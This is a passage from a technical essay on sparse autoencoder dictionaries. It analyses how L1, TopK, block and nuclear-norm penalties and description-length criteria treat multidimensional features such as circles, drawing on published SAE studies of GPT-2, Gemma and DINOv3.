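L0 gives the alternatives equal scores only if the reconstruction has to be exact. Some SAEs instead minimize the squared error plus a fixed penalty μ for each active atom. A point on a unit circle at angle φ from the nearest atom can then be reconstructed exactly with two atoms, for a loss of 2μ, or approximately with one, for a loss of μ + sin²φ. Using one atom gives the lower loss if sin²φ is less than μ.

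With μ = 0.01, using one atom gives a lower loss than using two when the point is within 5.7 degrees of an atom. With four perpendicular rays, only about an eighth of the circle is that close, and the mean loss is 0.0192. With 32 rays, every point is close enough, and the mean loss is 0.0132. More rays reduce it towards 0.01. An L0 penalty can therefore favour tiling too, but most of the benefit appears only once there are enough atoms for a single active one to be accurate. With an L1 penalty, even one extra atom helps over a wide range of angles.

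TopK has no explicit penalty on active atoms, but an active atom that the circle doesn't use can reduce the error on another feature, and this reduction acts as an implicit penalty, like μ. If s is large enough to reconstruct everything exactly, the implicit penalty is zero and the tie remains. If s is too small, TopK training can favour tiling for the same reason as an L0 penalty, and how strongly depends on what else is active.

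### Competition between common and rare features

If an SAE uses an extra atom for a circle, it can't use that atom for another feature. Even a small preference for tiling could therefore leave too few atoms for other features, because tiling a common feature lowers the loss slightly on many inputs. Michaud and colleagues modelled this competition by adapting Ari Brill's 2024 account of how neural networks divide their capacity among different parts of the data.

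They assume that each atom is active only when its own feature is present and lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular to each other. The SAE's loss is then a sum over features. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of the inputs and receives nᵢ atoms, the total loss is

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …,

where L(n) is the loss on a feature with n atoms. The nᵢ must add up to the number of atoms in the dictionary, which we can call M. The features are numbered from the most common to the rarest, and their frequencies fall as pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1 + α)).

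If every feature is one-dimensional and has a fixed strength, one atom is enough for each. The best dictionary then covers the M most common features, and the total loss falls as M^(−α). A multidimensional feature can use additional atoms, and the model represents its loss with n atoms as L(n) = n^(−β). A small β means the loss falls slowly and each feature can use many atoms.

At the best allocation, moving an atom from one feature to another brings no gain. The saving from one more atom for feature i is β · pᵢ · nᵢ^(−(1 + β)), so this quantity has to be equal for all features that have atoms. Solving for nᵢ gives

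nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

Let D be the number of features the SAE discovers, that is, the features with at least one atom. The rarest of these has about one atom, so nᵢ is approximately (D/i)^γ. Adding up the atoms gives

M ≈ D^γ · (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ)).

When β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows like D^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). The powers of D then combine to give D ≈ (1 − γ) · M, so discoveries keep pace with the size of the dictionary. When β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant however many terms it has. M is then proportional to D^γ, which means

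D ∝ M^((1 + β)/(1 + α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features. About a third of its atoms go to the most common feature. The total loss still falls smoothly, as M^(−β), so a steady drop in loss as the dictionary grows doesn't show that an SAE is finding new features.

Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was multidimensional and all the others were one-dimensional, needing one atom each, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the multidimensional feature.

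We can check this result by setting the saving from one more atom on that feature, β · n^(−(1 + β)), equal to the saving from discovering the next rare feature, i^(−1.5). The table gives the solutions for several values of β. Its last column shows the span dimension k at which L1 tiling would have exponent β, since the excess L1 falls as n^(−2/(k − 1)).

| β | Atoms on the multidimensional feature | Other features found | Matching k |
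|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 million | 2.9 million | 41 |
| 0.29 | 85 million | 15 million | 8 |
| 0.5 | 39 million | 61 million | 5 |
| 1 | 1 million | 99 million | 3 |
| 2 | about 13,000 | nearly 100 million | 2 |

The first row matches the simulation. The last row suggests that circles would do little harm, even if an SAE tiled them as finely as L1 allows. The table overstates the number of atoms a circle would receive, because it assumes that tiling accounts for as large a share of the loss as discovering a feature. With λ = 0.1, the nth atom on a unit circle lowers the loss by about 0.56/n³ on each input that contains the circle, while the first atom for a one-dimensional feature of strength 1 lowers it by about 0.4. A circle a million times as common as the rarest discovered feature would therefore receive about 110 atoms, and one a thousand times as common would receive about 11.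 Crowding out is a greater concern for features that fill many dimensions.

### Whether real SAEs are in this regime

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether crowding out happens in practice, because nobody knows α or β for real activations. They looked at how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Sorted from most to least active, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 in two SAEs, which they took to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a slip, because the slope in their model is −(1 + α). These slopes would give α values of −0.26 and −0.43, and no positive β is below a negative α. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies. If an SAE tiles its common features, each of their latents is active less often than the feature, which makes the slope shallower.

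A more speculative estimate of α, based on the rate at which language models improve with size, is 0.07 or 0.34. L1 tiling would crowd out rare features only if common ones filled at least seven dimensions at α = 0.34, or about thirty at α = 0.07.

Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. This is the slope of the total loss, which includes a minimum L1 that adding atoms cannot remove. The allocation depends only on the rest of the loss, which falls faster than the total, so a β of 0.05 probably overstates how many atoms such a feature would get.

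When a feature's strength varied as well as its direction, the loss in their toy experiments stopped falling at about 2k latents. They consider this the strongest argument against crowding out. The L1 penalty can't explain it, because the L1 of an exact code is proportional to the strength of the input. With optimal codes, tiling therefore reduces the penalty by the same fraction at every strength.

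The encoder is a more likely explanation, in line with the objection raised in the 2024 forum discussion. A ReLU latent is active when the input's component along its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. Suppose 24 latents lie 15 degrees apart, each with a threshold that makes it active for inputs of strength 1 within 15 degrees of its direction. At strength 2 each is active within 61 degrees, so eight or nine are active together, and at strength 0.5 none are. Two perpendicular directions and their opposites need no threshold and give the correct coefficients at every strength. A standard SAE may therefore learn these 2k atoms because its encoder can't produce the lower-penalty code. If so, an SAE with a better encoder but the same L1 penalty would tile more.

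## What penalties on whole blocks prefer

Adding atoms inside a subspace lowers an L1 penalty because L1 adds up the coefficients one by one. A penalty on whole blocks instead adds up the lengths of the blocks' coordinate vectors. This removes the incentive to tile a circle with many atoms, but it doesn't determine how large the blocks should be and can favour putting unrelated features into the same block.

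### Block TopK, the group norm and the block soft-threshold

The encoder of a block SAE computes a vector z_g of b coordinates for each block g, with Euclidean length ‖z_g‖. Block TopK keeps the s blocks with the longest vectors and sets the others to zero. The group norm is the sum ‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … over all blocks, and an SAE can add it to its loss with a strength λ, as with L1. The activation function that goes with this penalty is the block soft-threshold, which shortens each z_g by a fixed amount θ without changing its direction, or sets z_g to zero if its length is below θ. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of both kinds on image models in *Structuring Sparsity*.

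For an isolated feature and a block with perpendicular unit directions, soft-thresholding with θ = λ gives the coordinates that minimize half the squared error plus the group-norm penalty. At the 45-degree point on a unit circle with λ = 0.1, both coordinates shrink from 0.707 to 0.636, leaving a residual of length 0.1. L1 with two perpendicular atoms leaves a residual of length 0.141 there, which is longer than λ, so adding a diagonal atom could lower the total loss. Under the group norm, the residual has length λ at every angle. Adding an atom or block in the plane with a coefficient of size t therefore never helps, because it lowers the error term by less than λt and adds λt to the penalty.

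None of these three rules depends on which basis is used inside a block. The point at 40 degrees has coordinates 0.77 and 0.64 in the basis u and v, and coordinates 1 and 0 after the basis turns by 40 degrees. Its L1 norm falls from 1.41 to 1, but its length is 1 in both bases. Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty on the feature itself should not depend on the arbitrary choice of basis. Such a penalty can depend only on length, because a rotation can carry any coordinate vector to any other of the same length. For the same reason, they leave out the ReLU, which would restrict each block to a cone that depends on the basis.

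Fel and colleagues therefore replace the basis that training happens to produce with the block's principal components, ordered by how much the contributions vary along each. This determines the directions for an elongated feature, but not for an evenly filled circle, which varies equally in every direction of its plane.

### The group norm as the limit of tiling

*The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) extends the L1 norm to dictionaries that may contain infinitely many atoms. It defines the atomic norm of x as the smallest possible sum of coefficients when x is written as a combination of atoms with non-negative coefficients. If the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors and their negatives, this is the L1 norm of x's coordinates along those vectors.

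Suppose the dictionary contains every unit vector in a subspace. For any x in that subspace, one of these atoms points along x, so the code with the lowest penalty uses only that atom. The atomic norm of x is then its Euclidean length, as *The Ordered Weighted ℓ₁ Norm* (2014) notes. The group norm of a single block with perpendicular unit directions is the same.

The argument extends to several blocks. Suppose the dictionary contains every unit vector in every block's subspace. In any code for x, the atoms from one block add up to that block's contribution, and the L1 norm of their coefficients is at least the contribution's length. A single atom in the contribution's direction can replace them, with a coefficient equal to that length. The code with the smallest L1 norm therefore has at most one active atom per block, and its L1 norm equals the group norm of x. Rao, Recht and Nowak (2011)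 proved this in *Tight Measurement Bounds for Exact Recovery of Structured Sparse Signals* for blocks that are groups of coordinates. Their proof allows the groups to overlap, in which case the norm is the smallest total length over all ways of dividing x among them. *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to Compressive Imaging* (2012) applies the same construction to general subspaces.

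With optimal codes, L1 on the infinite dictionary and the group norm on the blocks give the same loss on every input at every λ, so blocks and atoms tie exactly for a second time. The number of active units is also the same, since one atom is active wherever one block is. On the unit circle with λ = 0.1, the block has an error term of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.09, for a total of 0.0950. The L1 risk approached this same value as the number of atoms grew.

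A finite dictionary can approximate the group norm but can't equal it throughout a plane. With finitely many atoms, the points whose L1 cost is at most 1 form a polygon with atoms at its corners. For a block, the points whose group norm is at most 1 form a disc. With several blocks, the region is the convex hull of one disc per block, as *Group Lasso with Overlaps* (2011) proves, and *Polar Alignment and Atomic Decomposition* (2019) points out that such a region is not a polyhedron. Keeping the L1 cost within 1% of the group norm at every point takes 23 rays for a circle and, by the area count from the covering argument, more than six million for a feature that fills eight dimensions.

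A feature with few values doesn't need this limit. For example, seven atoms at the seven weekdays have exactly the same L1 penalty as the block's penalty at every point that occurs. In general, a block differs from a fine tiling in dictionary size, which neither L1 nor the group norm penalizes. The encoder matters too, because for an isolated feature, a linear layer and a soft-threshold compute the block's best code exactly, while a standard SAE encoder can't do this for a fine tiling.

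### The prior behind block counting

Block TopK limits the number of active blocks, not the sum of their lengths. Fel and colleagues derive a penalty on this number from a probability model in which an activation is the sum of the active blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each direction. The dictionary is known, and each block has b perpendicular unit directions. Each block is active with probability p, independently of the others, and the coordinates of an active block are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius R.

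The derivation looks for the most probable code given x, or equivalently the code with the smallest negative log probability. Let x̂ be the reconstruction and V the volume of the b-dimensional ball. The noise contributes ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²). Each inactive block contributes −log(1 − p), and each active block contributes −log p + log V, wherever its coordinates lie in the ball. Multiplying by σ² and dropping constants leaves

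½ · ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² · log(V(1 − p)/p).

The count comes from the on-or-off choice and does not depend on the uniform distribution. A Gaussian distribution for the active coordinates gives the same kind of count plus a penalty on squared length, while a Laplace distribution on the block's length gives the group norm.

Fel and colleagues add that λ grows with b, so a larger block must remove more error to be worth activating. As written, however, the formula depends on the unit of measurement. With p = 0.1 and b = 2, λ is 3.3σ² if R = 1 and −1.3σ² if R = 0.1, and a negative λ would reward active blocks. The unit matters because the formula compares the probability that the coordinates are exactly zero with a probability density at other points.

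We can avoid this for an isolated block by comparing the total probability that it is active with the probability that it isn't. If R is well above the noise level σ, the comparison replaces V by V/(2πσ²)^(b/2), which is roughly the number of positions in the ball that can be told apart despite the noise. For R = 10σ and p = 0.1, the penalty is then 4.3σ² for b = 1, 6.1σ² for b = 2 and 7.8σ² for b = 3. The penalty therefore does grow with b, but how much depends on the noise level, which nobody knows for a network's activations.

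The derivation assumes blocks, so it can't show that a network uses them. With b = 1, the same steps give a penalty on the number of active atoms, which is L0. The derivation also assumes a known dictionary and partition, so it covers how to choose the active blocks but not how to find the right partition. Choosing the best active blocks is computationally hard in general, and block TopK with a one-layer encoder only approximates that choice.

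### When one block costs less than several

Block TopK, the group norm and the block count all allow duplicate blocks. For example, two identical blocks in the plane of a circle can each handle half of the angles. Every input still has one active block and the same group norm and error as with a single block, so something else has to discourage this kind of splitting.

Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty on the dictionary itself. Block g contributes W_g x for an input x, where the matrix W_g is the product of the block's encoder and decoder. Their penalty is λ times the sum of the nuclear norms of these matrices. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the nuclear norm as another atomic norm, whose atoms are rank-one matrices. A matrix that leaves vectors in a k-dimensional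 subspace unchanged and sends vectors perpendicular to it to zero has a nuclear norm of k. The penalty does not depend on how often the block is active.

Their recovery theorem, like their L1 result, concerns a single feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius r. It assumes one active block per input, a block size b of at least k, and a λ between 0 and r²/k. Under these conditions, every global minimum of the expected squared error plus the penalty sends almost every input to the same block. That block's matrix is

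(1 − λk/(2r²)) · P,

where P is the projection onto the feature's subspace. All other blocks have a matrix of zero, and so do any spare dimensions in the active block. The limit on λ means that the reconstruction keeps more than half of the input's length. From λ = 2r²/k upwards, reconstructing nothing would be optimal.

For the unit circle with λ = 0.1, the best single block multiplies every point by 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 and the nuclear norm is 1.8, so the total loss is 0.19. If one block instead handles the two opposite quarters of the circle around u and −u, and another handles the quarters around v and −v, the total loss is 0.333 even with the best matrix for each. Even a short arc of the circle spans the whole plane, so each block needs two singular values of 1 to reconstruct its points exactly, and splitting the circle penalizes the same two dimensions twice.

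The proof relies on how much error a block can remove per unit of nuclear norm. This depends on the average squared component, in each direction, of the inputs that the block handles, counting all other inputs as zero. If one block handles every input, this average is r²/k in every direction of the subspace. If a second block handles a positive share of the inputs, each block's average is below r²/k in every direction. Both blocks then remove less error per unit of penalty, so no such split can reach the minimum.

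The theorem compares one block with several blocks, not with single atoms. A penalty on the dictionary could also discourage tiling in an ordinary SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi note that the nuclear norm of W_g is the minimum, over all ways of factoring W_g, of half the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights, so penalizing it works like weight decay. With unit encoder weights, the atoms u, −u, v and −v have a total nuclear norm of 4, compared with 2 for an exact block. If coefficients could be negative, u and v alone would total 2, the same as the block. The theorem therefore supports using few directions but gives no reason to group them.

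The proof also covers only one feature. Each input then activates one block, so the averages for the separate blocks add up to the average for the whole sphere. An activation with several features needs several active blocks, and the error left by one depends on the others. The proof also relies on the even distribution to ensure that any region with positive probability varies in all k directions. Without it, a block may need fewer directions, as when a block receives only one weekday and needs only one direction.

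When an input contains several features, the encoder also has to select the right blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a guarantee that a step-by-step search algorithm will find them if the dictionary is known, the inputs are noiseless, and the number of active blocks is below ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks. Their GPT-2 SAE keeps 20 blocks active, so μ would have to be below 0.026. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, and μ is the largest value over all pairs of blocks, so the SAE probably doesn't meet this condition. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a one-layer encoder, a case Dalili and Mahdavi leave open.

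### Block size and merging

Reconstruction can't determine the block size b, because a larger block can reconstruct anything a smaller one can by leaving directions unused. Fel and colleagues confirmed this on activations from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. With the number of blocks G and active blocks s fixed, every increase in b raised the share of variance explained on new data. They therefore chose b by description length.

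Block size also affects which features end up together. Suppose two independent one-dimensional features each occur with probability p. In separate blocks, they activate 2p blocks per input on average. In a shared block, they activate one block whenever at least one of them is present, which happens with probability

2p − p².

Counting active blocks can reward merging features, much as counting active atoms can reward splitting them. If two features are each active independently with probability p = 0.1, merging them into one block lowers the average number of active blocks from 0.20 to 0.19. Merging six such features lowers it from 0.60 to 0.47. The merged description looks sparser, even though the subspace, the reconstruction and the number of non-zero coefficients stay the same.

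The saving equals the probability that both features occur together. It is zero for features that never co-occur and half of the total for features that always do. A genuine two-dimensional feature usually needs both coordinates at once, so its saving is near the upper end of this range. But the block count changes smoothly with co-occurrence, so it gives no threshold for treating two features as one.

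The group norm has the same bias. When two perpendicular features are both present, putting them in one block reduces the penalty by as much as adding an atom for their combination does under L1. With p = 0.1 and features of strength 1, merging lowers the average group norm from 0.200 to 0.194.

A penalty that grows with block size could prevent merging. At p = 0.1, merging stops reducing the penalty once the penalty on a block of two directions is about 5% higher than on a block of one, and in the noise example above it is over 40% higher. But the SAEs of both Fel and colleagues and Dalili and Mahdavi give every block in a dictionary the same b. An active block with spare directions then gets the same penalty as a full one, so a second feature can use the spare directions without increasing the penalty. The nuclear norm doesn't prevent merging either, because two perpendicular one-dimensional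 features have two singular values in total, whether these belong to one matrix or two.

Merging features into one block also saves space in the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 SAE has 4,096 blocks of six directions. It can hold 24,576 one-dimensional features if six share each block, but only 4,096 if each has its own block. When features outnumber blocks, the saved space can favour merging even features that never occur together.

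One block in that SAE is active on days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies a different region of the block's six-dimensional space. The block may represent a single feature for calendar time, or several features that share it. Engels and colleagues found separate circles for weekdays, months and years in GPT-2, which fits the second reading, although the circles could also be parts of one larger feature. A single token rarely refers to both a weekday and a month, so putting these features in one block would only slightly reduce the number of active blocks, but it would free blocks for other features.

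## What description length decides

Counting active blocks can favour merging unrelated features, and counting active atoms can favour splitting related ones. Rebuilding an activation also requires the coefficient values and the dictionary, which neither count includes. Description length is the total number of bits needed to specify the active blocks or atoms, their coefficients and the dictionary.

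### Two-part codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, the indices and values of the active coefficients. The receiver uses these to rebuild the activations. The minimum description length principle is to choose, among the SAEs with acceptable error, the one that needs the fewest bits in total.

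For an activation with L0 non-zero coefficients and a dictionary of M atoms, they give an upper bound of about

L0 · (B + log₂ M)

bits. B is the number of bits for the value of each coefficient, and log₂ M is the number needed to name its atom. They compare three codes for GPT-2, with B = 7:

| Code | Active coefficients | Published bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| A public SAE with 25,000 atoms | 65 | 1,405 |
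| The activation itself, entry by entry | 768 | 5,376 |
| One atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens | 1 | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, appears to multiply two terms that should be added. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so specifying one of the possible 128-token sequences takes 128 · log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits. The bound adds 7 bits for the coefficient, which makes 2,006, whereas 13,993 is 1,999 × 7. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, but it explains only 93% of the variance, while Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two codes as lossless. They acknowledge that this gives the SAE an advantage.

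The corrected figure is high only because there are so many possible sequences. Naming one activation in a real collection of a billion takes just 30 bits, so an SAE that memorized the whole collection would easily beat the ordinary SAE if we ignored the dictionary. But storing each activation as an atom takes 5,376 bits, regardless of the collection's size. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their comparison because its share per activation shrinks as the data grow. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data.

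They also tested the principle on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same error, rounded the coefficients as coarsely as that error allowed, and computed the description length in bits from how often each rounded value occurred. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned atoms that resembled whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes, with atoms that resembled pen strokes, gave the shortest description. Minimizing description length can therefore keep dictionaries from growing ever wider, at least on simple data.

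### Splitting two Boolean features

Suppose two features, A and B, are each either absent or present at a fixed strength. One dictionary has an atom for A and an atom for B, and both atoms are active when both features are present. A split dictionary has three atoms, for A alone, B alone and the two together, and at most one is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

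If each feature occurs on 10% of activations, L0 and the bits needed to say which atoms are active are as follows:

| Both present | Dictionary | L0 | Bits, each atom coded separately | Bits, atoms coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | Two atoms | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | Three atoms | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 5% | Two atoms | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| 5% | Three atoms | 0.15 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

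Splitting always lowers L0 by the probability that both features are present. With separate coding, it lowers the number of bits only if the features occur together often enough, on at least about 2.5% of activations at these frequencies. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose using this threshold to decide when splitting is desirable.

A and B have only four possible combinations, and an ideal code for them takes the same number of bits with either dictionary, as the last column shows. The description lengths differ only because the sender codes each atom as if it were independent of the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this restriction independent additivity, and they impose it because a person should be able to understand each feature without checking which others are active.

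They relax it for features that depend on each other in a simple way. If every bird is an animal, the sender can first say whether "animal" is active, and send "bird" only if it is. With animals on 10% of inputs and birds on 5%, this takes 0.569 bits, compared with 0.573 for separate atoms for birds and other animals. They give groups of directions that activate together as another example of simple dependence. A sender can therefore code several directions jointly by using a block, but could also do so with ordinary atoms.

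### The four-part code for blocks

Fel and colleagues extend the calculation to blocks. For G blocks with s active, they add four terms:

log₂ C(G, s) + coefficients + residual + dictionary/N

The first is the support term. C(G, s) is the number of ways to choose s blocks from G, so its logarithm is the number of bits needed to name the active set if all sets are equally likely. Naming the units one at a time takes more bits because it also transmits their order. For the GPT-2 SAE above, dropping the order would save about 300 of the 1,405 bits.

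The coefficient and residual terms depend on δ, the permitted squared error per direction. Each time a block is active, a coordinate with variance σ² adds

½ · log₂(1 + σ²/δ)

bits, which is roughly what a Gaussian variable with that variance needs. The residual is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, and the same formula applies to its variance in each of its d principal directions. The dictionary term counts b(d − b) numbers per block, because rotating the basis inside a block doesn't change its subspace. Each number takes ½ · log₂ N bits, and the N activations share the total.

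Fel and colleagues consider the support term the most important. Suppose a dictionary has G = 1,000 blocks of dimension b = 3, and s = 10 of them are active. Naming the active blocks takes log₂ C(1,000, 10), or about 78 bits. An SAE with the same directions as separate atoms has 3,000 atoms, 30 of them active, and naming these takes log₂ C(3,000, 30), or about 239 bits. The block description saves about 161 bits on every activation.

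This saving assumes that the sender of the single atoms treats every set of 30 as equally likely. If the atoms activate in fixed groups of three, most of those sets never occur. The sender can transmit the grouping once, which takes about 19,200 bits for 3,000 atoms, and then name ten groups for each activation in 78 bits. Over a million activations, the grouping adds 0.02 bits to each. The 161-bit saving therefore comes from knowing which atoms activate together, which researchers can also learn by studying the atoms of an ordinary SAE after training.

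Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009) make the same comparison for sparse regression in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*. They measure the complexity of a set of active coefficients by its size plus the number of bits needed to name it. In their code, naming s groups takes s · log₂(2G) bits, compared with sb · log₂(Gb) for free atoms. With the numbers above, these are 110 and 347 bits. They showed that lower complexity allows more accurate estimates of the coefficients, so knowing the right groups can improve the estimates as well as shorten the description.

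They also devised a code that uses a graph instead of fixed groups. The graph links coefficients that are likely to be active together, and the sender names one coefficient in each connected set and then points to its active neighbours. In their example, each coefficient is a pixel linked to the four pixels around it, and the code takes log₂ of the number of coefficients for each connected set plus 5 bits for each active coefficient. At that rate, ten linked groups of three among 3,000 atoms would take about 266 bits, down from 347. That is about a third of the saving from a code designed for groups of three, which would take 110 bits.

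Huang and colleagues take the basis vectors and the structure as given, so their complexity measure has no term for the dictionary and does not by itself identify the right structure. They avoid the name "minimum description length" because their penalty differs from the standard penalty for choosing between models.

### An ideal code for the circle

We can test the argument for blocks using a circle of radius 1 and a permitted error of 5%. A tiled dictionary needs 63 rays if only one may be active at a time. The active ray's coefficient is always close to 1, so the sender can fix it in advance and only has to specify which atom is active, which takes log₂ 63 = 5.98 bits.

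With a block, the sender can divide the circle into 63 equal arcs and send the number of the arc that contains the point. This also takes 5.98 bits and has the same worst-case error. Both codes must also indicate that the circle is present and include the radius if it varies. The two descriptions are therefore equally long for each activation, although the block has only one possible support and the tiled dictionary has 63.

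The smallest convenient dictionary, with atoms u, −u, v and −v, gives the same result. The sender needs one bit for each opposite pair to say which atom is active, just as it needs one bit for the sign of each coordinate with the block. The absolute values are the same in both descriptions.

The dictionary breaks the tie, because the tiled dictionary has 61 more atoms than the block has directions. With 768 numbers per atom and 8 bits per number, the extra atoms add

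61 · 768 · 8 = 374,784 bits.

If the circle occurs 10,000 times in the data, this is 37 bits per occurrence, about six times the 6 bits for the angle. If it occurs a million times, this is 0.37 bits. The two extra atoms in the four-atom dictionary add 12,288 bits, or 0.01 bits per occurrence over a million. The block always has the smaller total under these ideal codes, but the difference per activation becomes tiny with enough data.

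A slightly inefficient code can then reverse the result. Fel and colleagues' formula treats the circle's two coordinates as independent Gaussian variables, each with a variance of ½. At the same average squared error as the 63 rays, it gives 10.2 bits for the pair. The coefficients of the tiled atoms hardly vary, so the formula gives almost no bits for them, and naming the atom still takes 6 bits. The block's extra 4.2 bits encode a radius that never changes. After about 88,000 occurrences, the tiled description becomes shorter than the block's, even though the circle lies in a single plane.

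The dictionary's size in bits also depends on the code. Since all 63 atoms lie in one plane, the sender could transmit u and v and then each atom's angle in 8 bits. The angles take 504 bits in total, instead of the 374,784 bits for 61 complete atoms. But the sender must know that the atoms share a plane, so this shorter description already contains the block.

For features that fill more dimensions, the size of the dictionary can matter even with a great deal of data. Reconstructing an eight-dimensional feature to within 5% error with one active atom requires more than 4.3 billion atoms, which take about 26 trillion bits to store. An SAE can avoid this by activating several atoms at once. Eight perpendicular directions and their opposites reconstruct the feature exactly, and the eight opposites add only 49,152 bits. A block therefore has a far shorter description than a fine tiling of a high-dimensional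 feature, but only a slightly shorter one than a modest set of atoms that are active together.

### The best block size in DINOv3

On real activations, Fel and colleagues first had to decide how much error to permit. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear classifiers trained on the unrounded activations. Image classification and segmentation were nearly unaffected until only about 80% of the variance remained, an error of 20%. Depth estimation needed about 90%, an error of 10%, to keep 95% of its accuracy. Rounding spreads the error over all directions, but an SAE can miss a rare feature completely, so an SAE that explains 80% of the variance could damage some tasks more than rounding does.

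They trained 96 SAEs of each of three types on activations from the last layer, with block sizes from 1 to 32, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active blocks. Their main type uses block TopK, keeps the directions within each block perpendicular, and uses the decoder's directions as its encoder. At the 20% error level, blocks of several directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions for every number of blocks and active blocks. The best block size was between 2 and 4 and fell as the dictionary widened.

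The other types gave less consistent results. For block TopK with a separately trained encoder, the best size was between 1 and 3, so in some settings single atoms gave the shortest description. SAEs with a group-norm penalty tolerated the largest blocks but had larger residuals. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid of block sizes is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value of b.

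We would expect the decline with width if blocks and atoms can substitute for each other. A wider dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks, so large blocks are less necessary. The best b therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network, and we can't read it directly as the dimension of the network's features.

These curves also don't show the saving in the support term that Fel and colleagues emphasize. Along each curve, G and s stay fixed while b grows, so the support term is the same for blocks and for single atoms. The SAE with b = 3 has three times as many directions and active coefficients as the one with b = 1. Its description can be shorter only if the smaller residual saves more than the longer coefficient and dictionary terms add.

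Such a gain is possible because a block sends its coordinates only when it is active, while the residual is coded the same way on every activation, whether or not the feature is present. Suppose an isolated feature occurs on 1% of activations and has a variance of 10δ in one direction when present. Sending that coordinate in a block adds an average of 0.017 bits per activation, while leaving the variation in the residual adds 0.069 bits.

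The formula for the residual may exaggerate this gain. Under the standard rate for Gaussian variables, a direction with variance δ or less needs no bits, because ignoring it keeps the error within the limit. Fel and colleagues use a smoother formula that gives half a bit for a variance of exactly δ, so a residual with variance δ in all 768 directions would take 384 bits even though it could be ignored. They chose this formula because it makes the best block size less sensitive to δ. But the two formulas differ most when the residual is close to the permitted error, as it should be for many useful SAEs. The smoother formula then counts a smaller residual as a saving in bits even if the task doesn't need the reduction, and larger blocks always reduce the residual.

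A comparison with equal numbers of directions and coefficients would use 16,384 two-dimensional blocks, with 32 active, and 32,768 single atoms, with 64 active. The support term would then be 330 bits for the blocks and 664 bits for the atoms. This does favour blocks, but a joint code for atoms that often activate together would narrow the gap. Such a code would also shorten the single-atom descriptions in the published curves if atoms that share a feature depend on each other more strongly than whole blocks do.

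### What stable rank measures

The best block size applies to the whole dictionary, so Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block uses. They relied mainly on the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance in its strongest direction. It is 1 if the block uses only one direction and b if it uses all b directions equally. The mean stable rank levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 directions, and they concluded that DINOv3's features are three-dimensional on average.

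Stable rank is easy to mistake for a count of dimensions, but it mostly reflects how dominant the strongest direction is. A second measure, the effective rank, takes the whole distribution of variance into account. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares of variance in the different directions. The two can differ widely for a block with 16 directions:

| How the variance is distributed | Stable rank | Effective rank |
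|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1 | 1 |
| In two directions, in a ratio of 9 to 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Equally in three directions | 3 | 3 |
| One third in one direction, the rest equally in the other 15 | 3 | 11.5 |

The last row is close to what Fel and colleagues found. In their SAEs with block TopK and b = 16, the mean effective rank was 60% to 66% of the available dimensions, or about 10. A typical block therefore had a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones. The weaker directions may belong to the block's feature, but they could also come from other features that the block partly reconstructs.

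Both measures also depend on how the SAE was trained. With a group-norm penalty, the effective rank at b = 16 was about 2.7, or 17% of the available dimensions. The network and its activations were the same, so at least part of the difference between 10 and 2.7 comes from the SAEs.

An average stable rank of 3 could also come from very different blocks, such as equal numbers with stable ranks of 1 and 5. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post about the same work, that blocks with 16 directions rarely have a stable rank above 4. That makes this mixture unlikely, but the mean alone does not show how many blocks have a stable rank close to 1.

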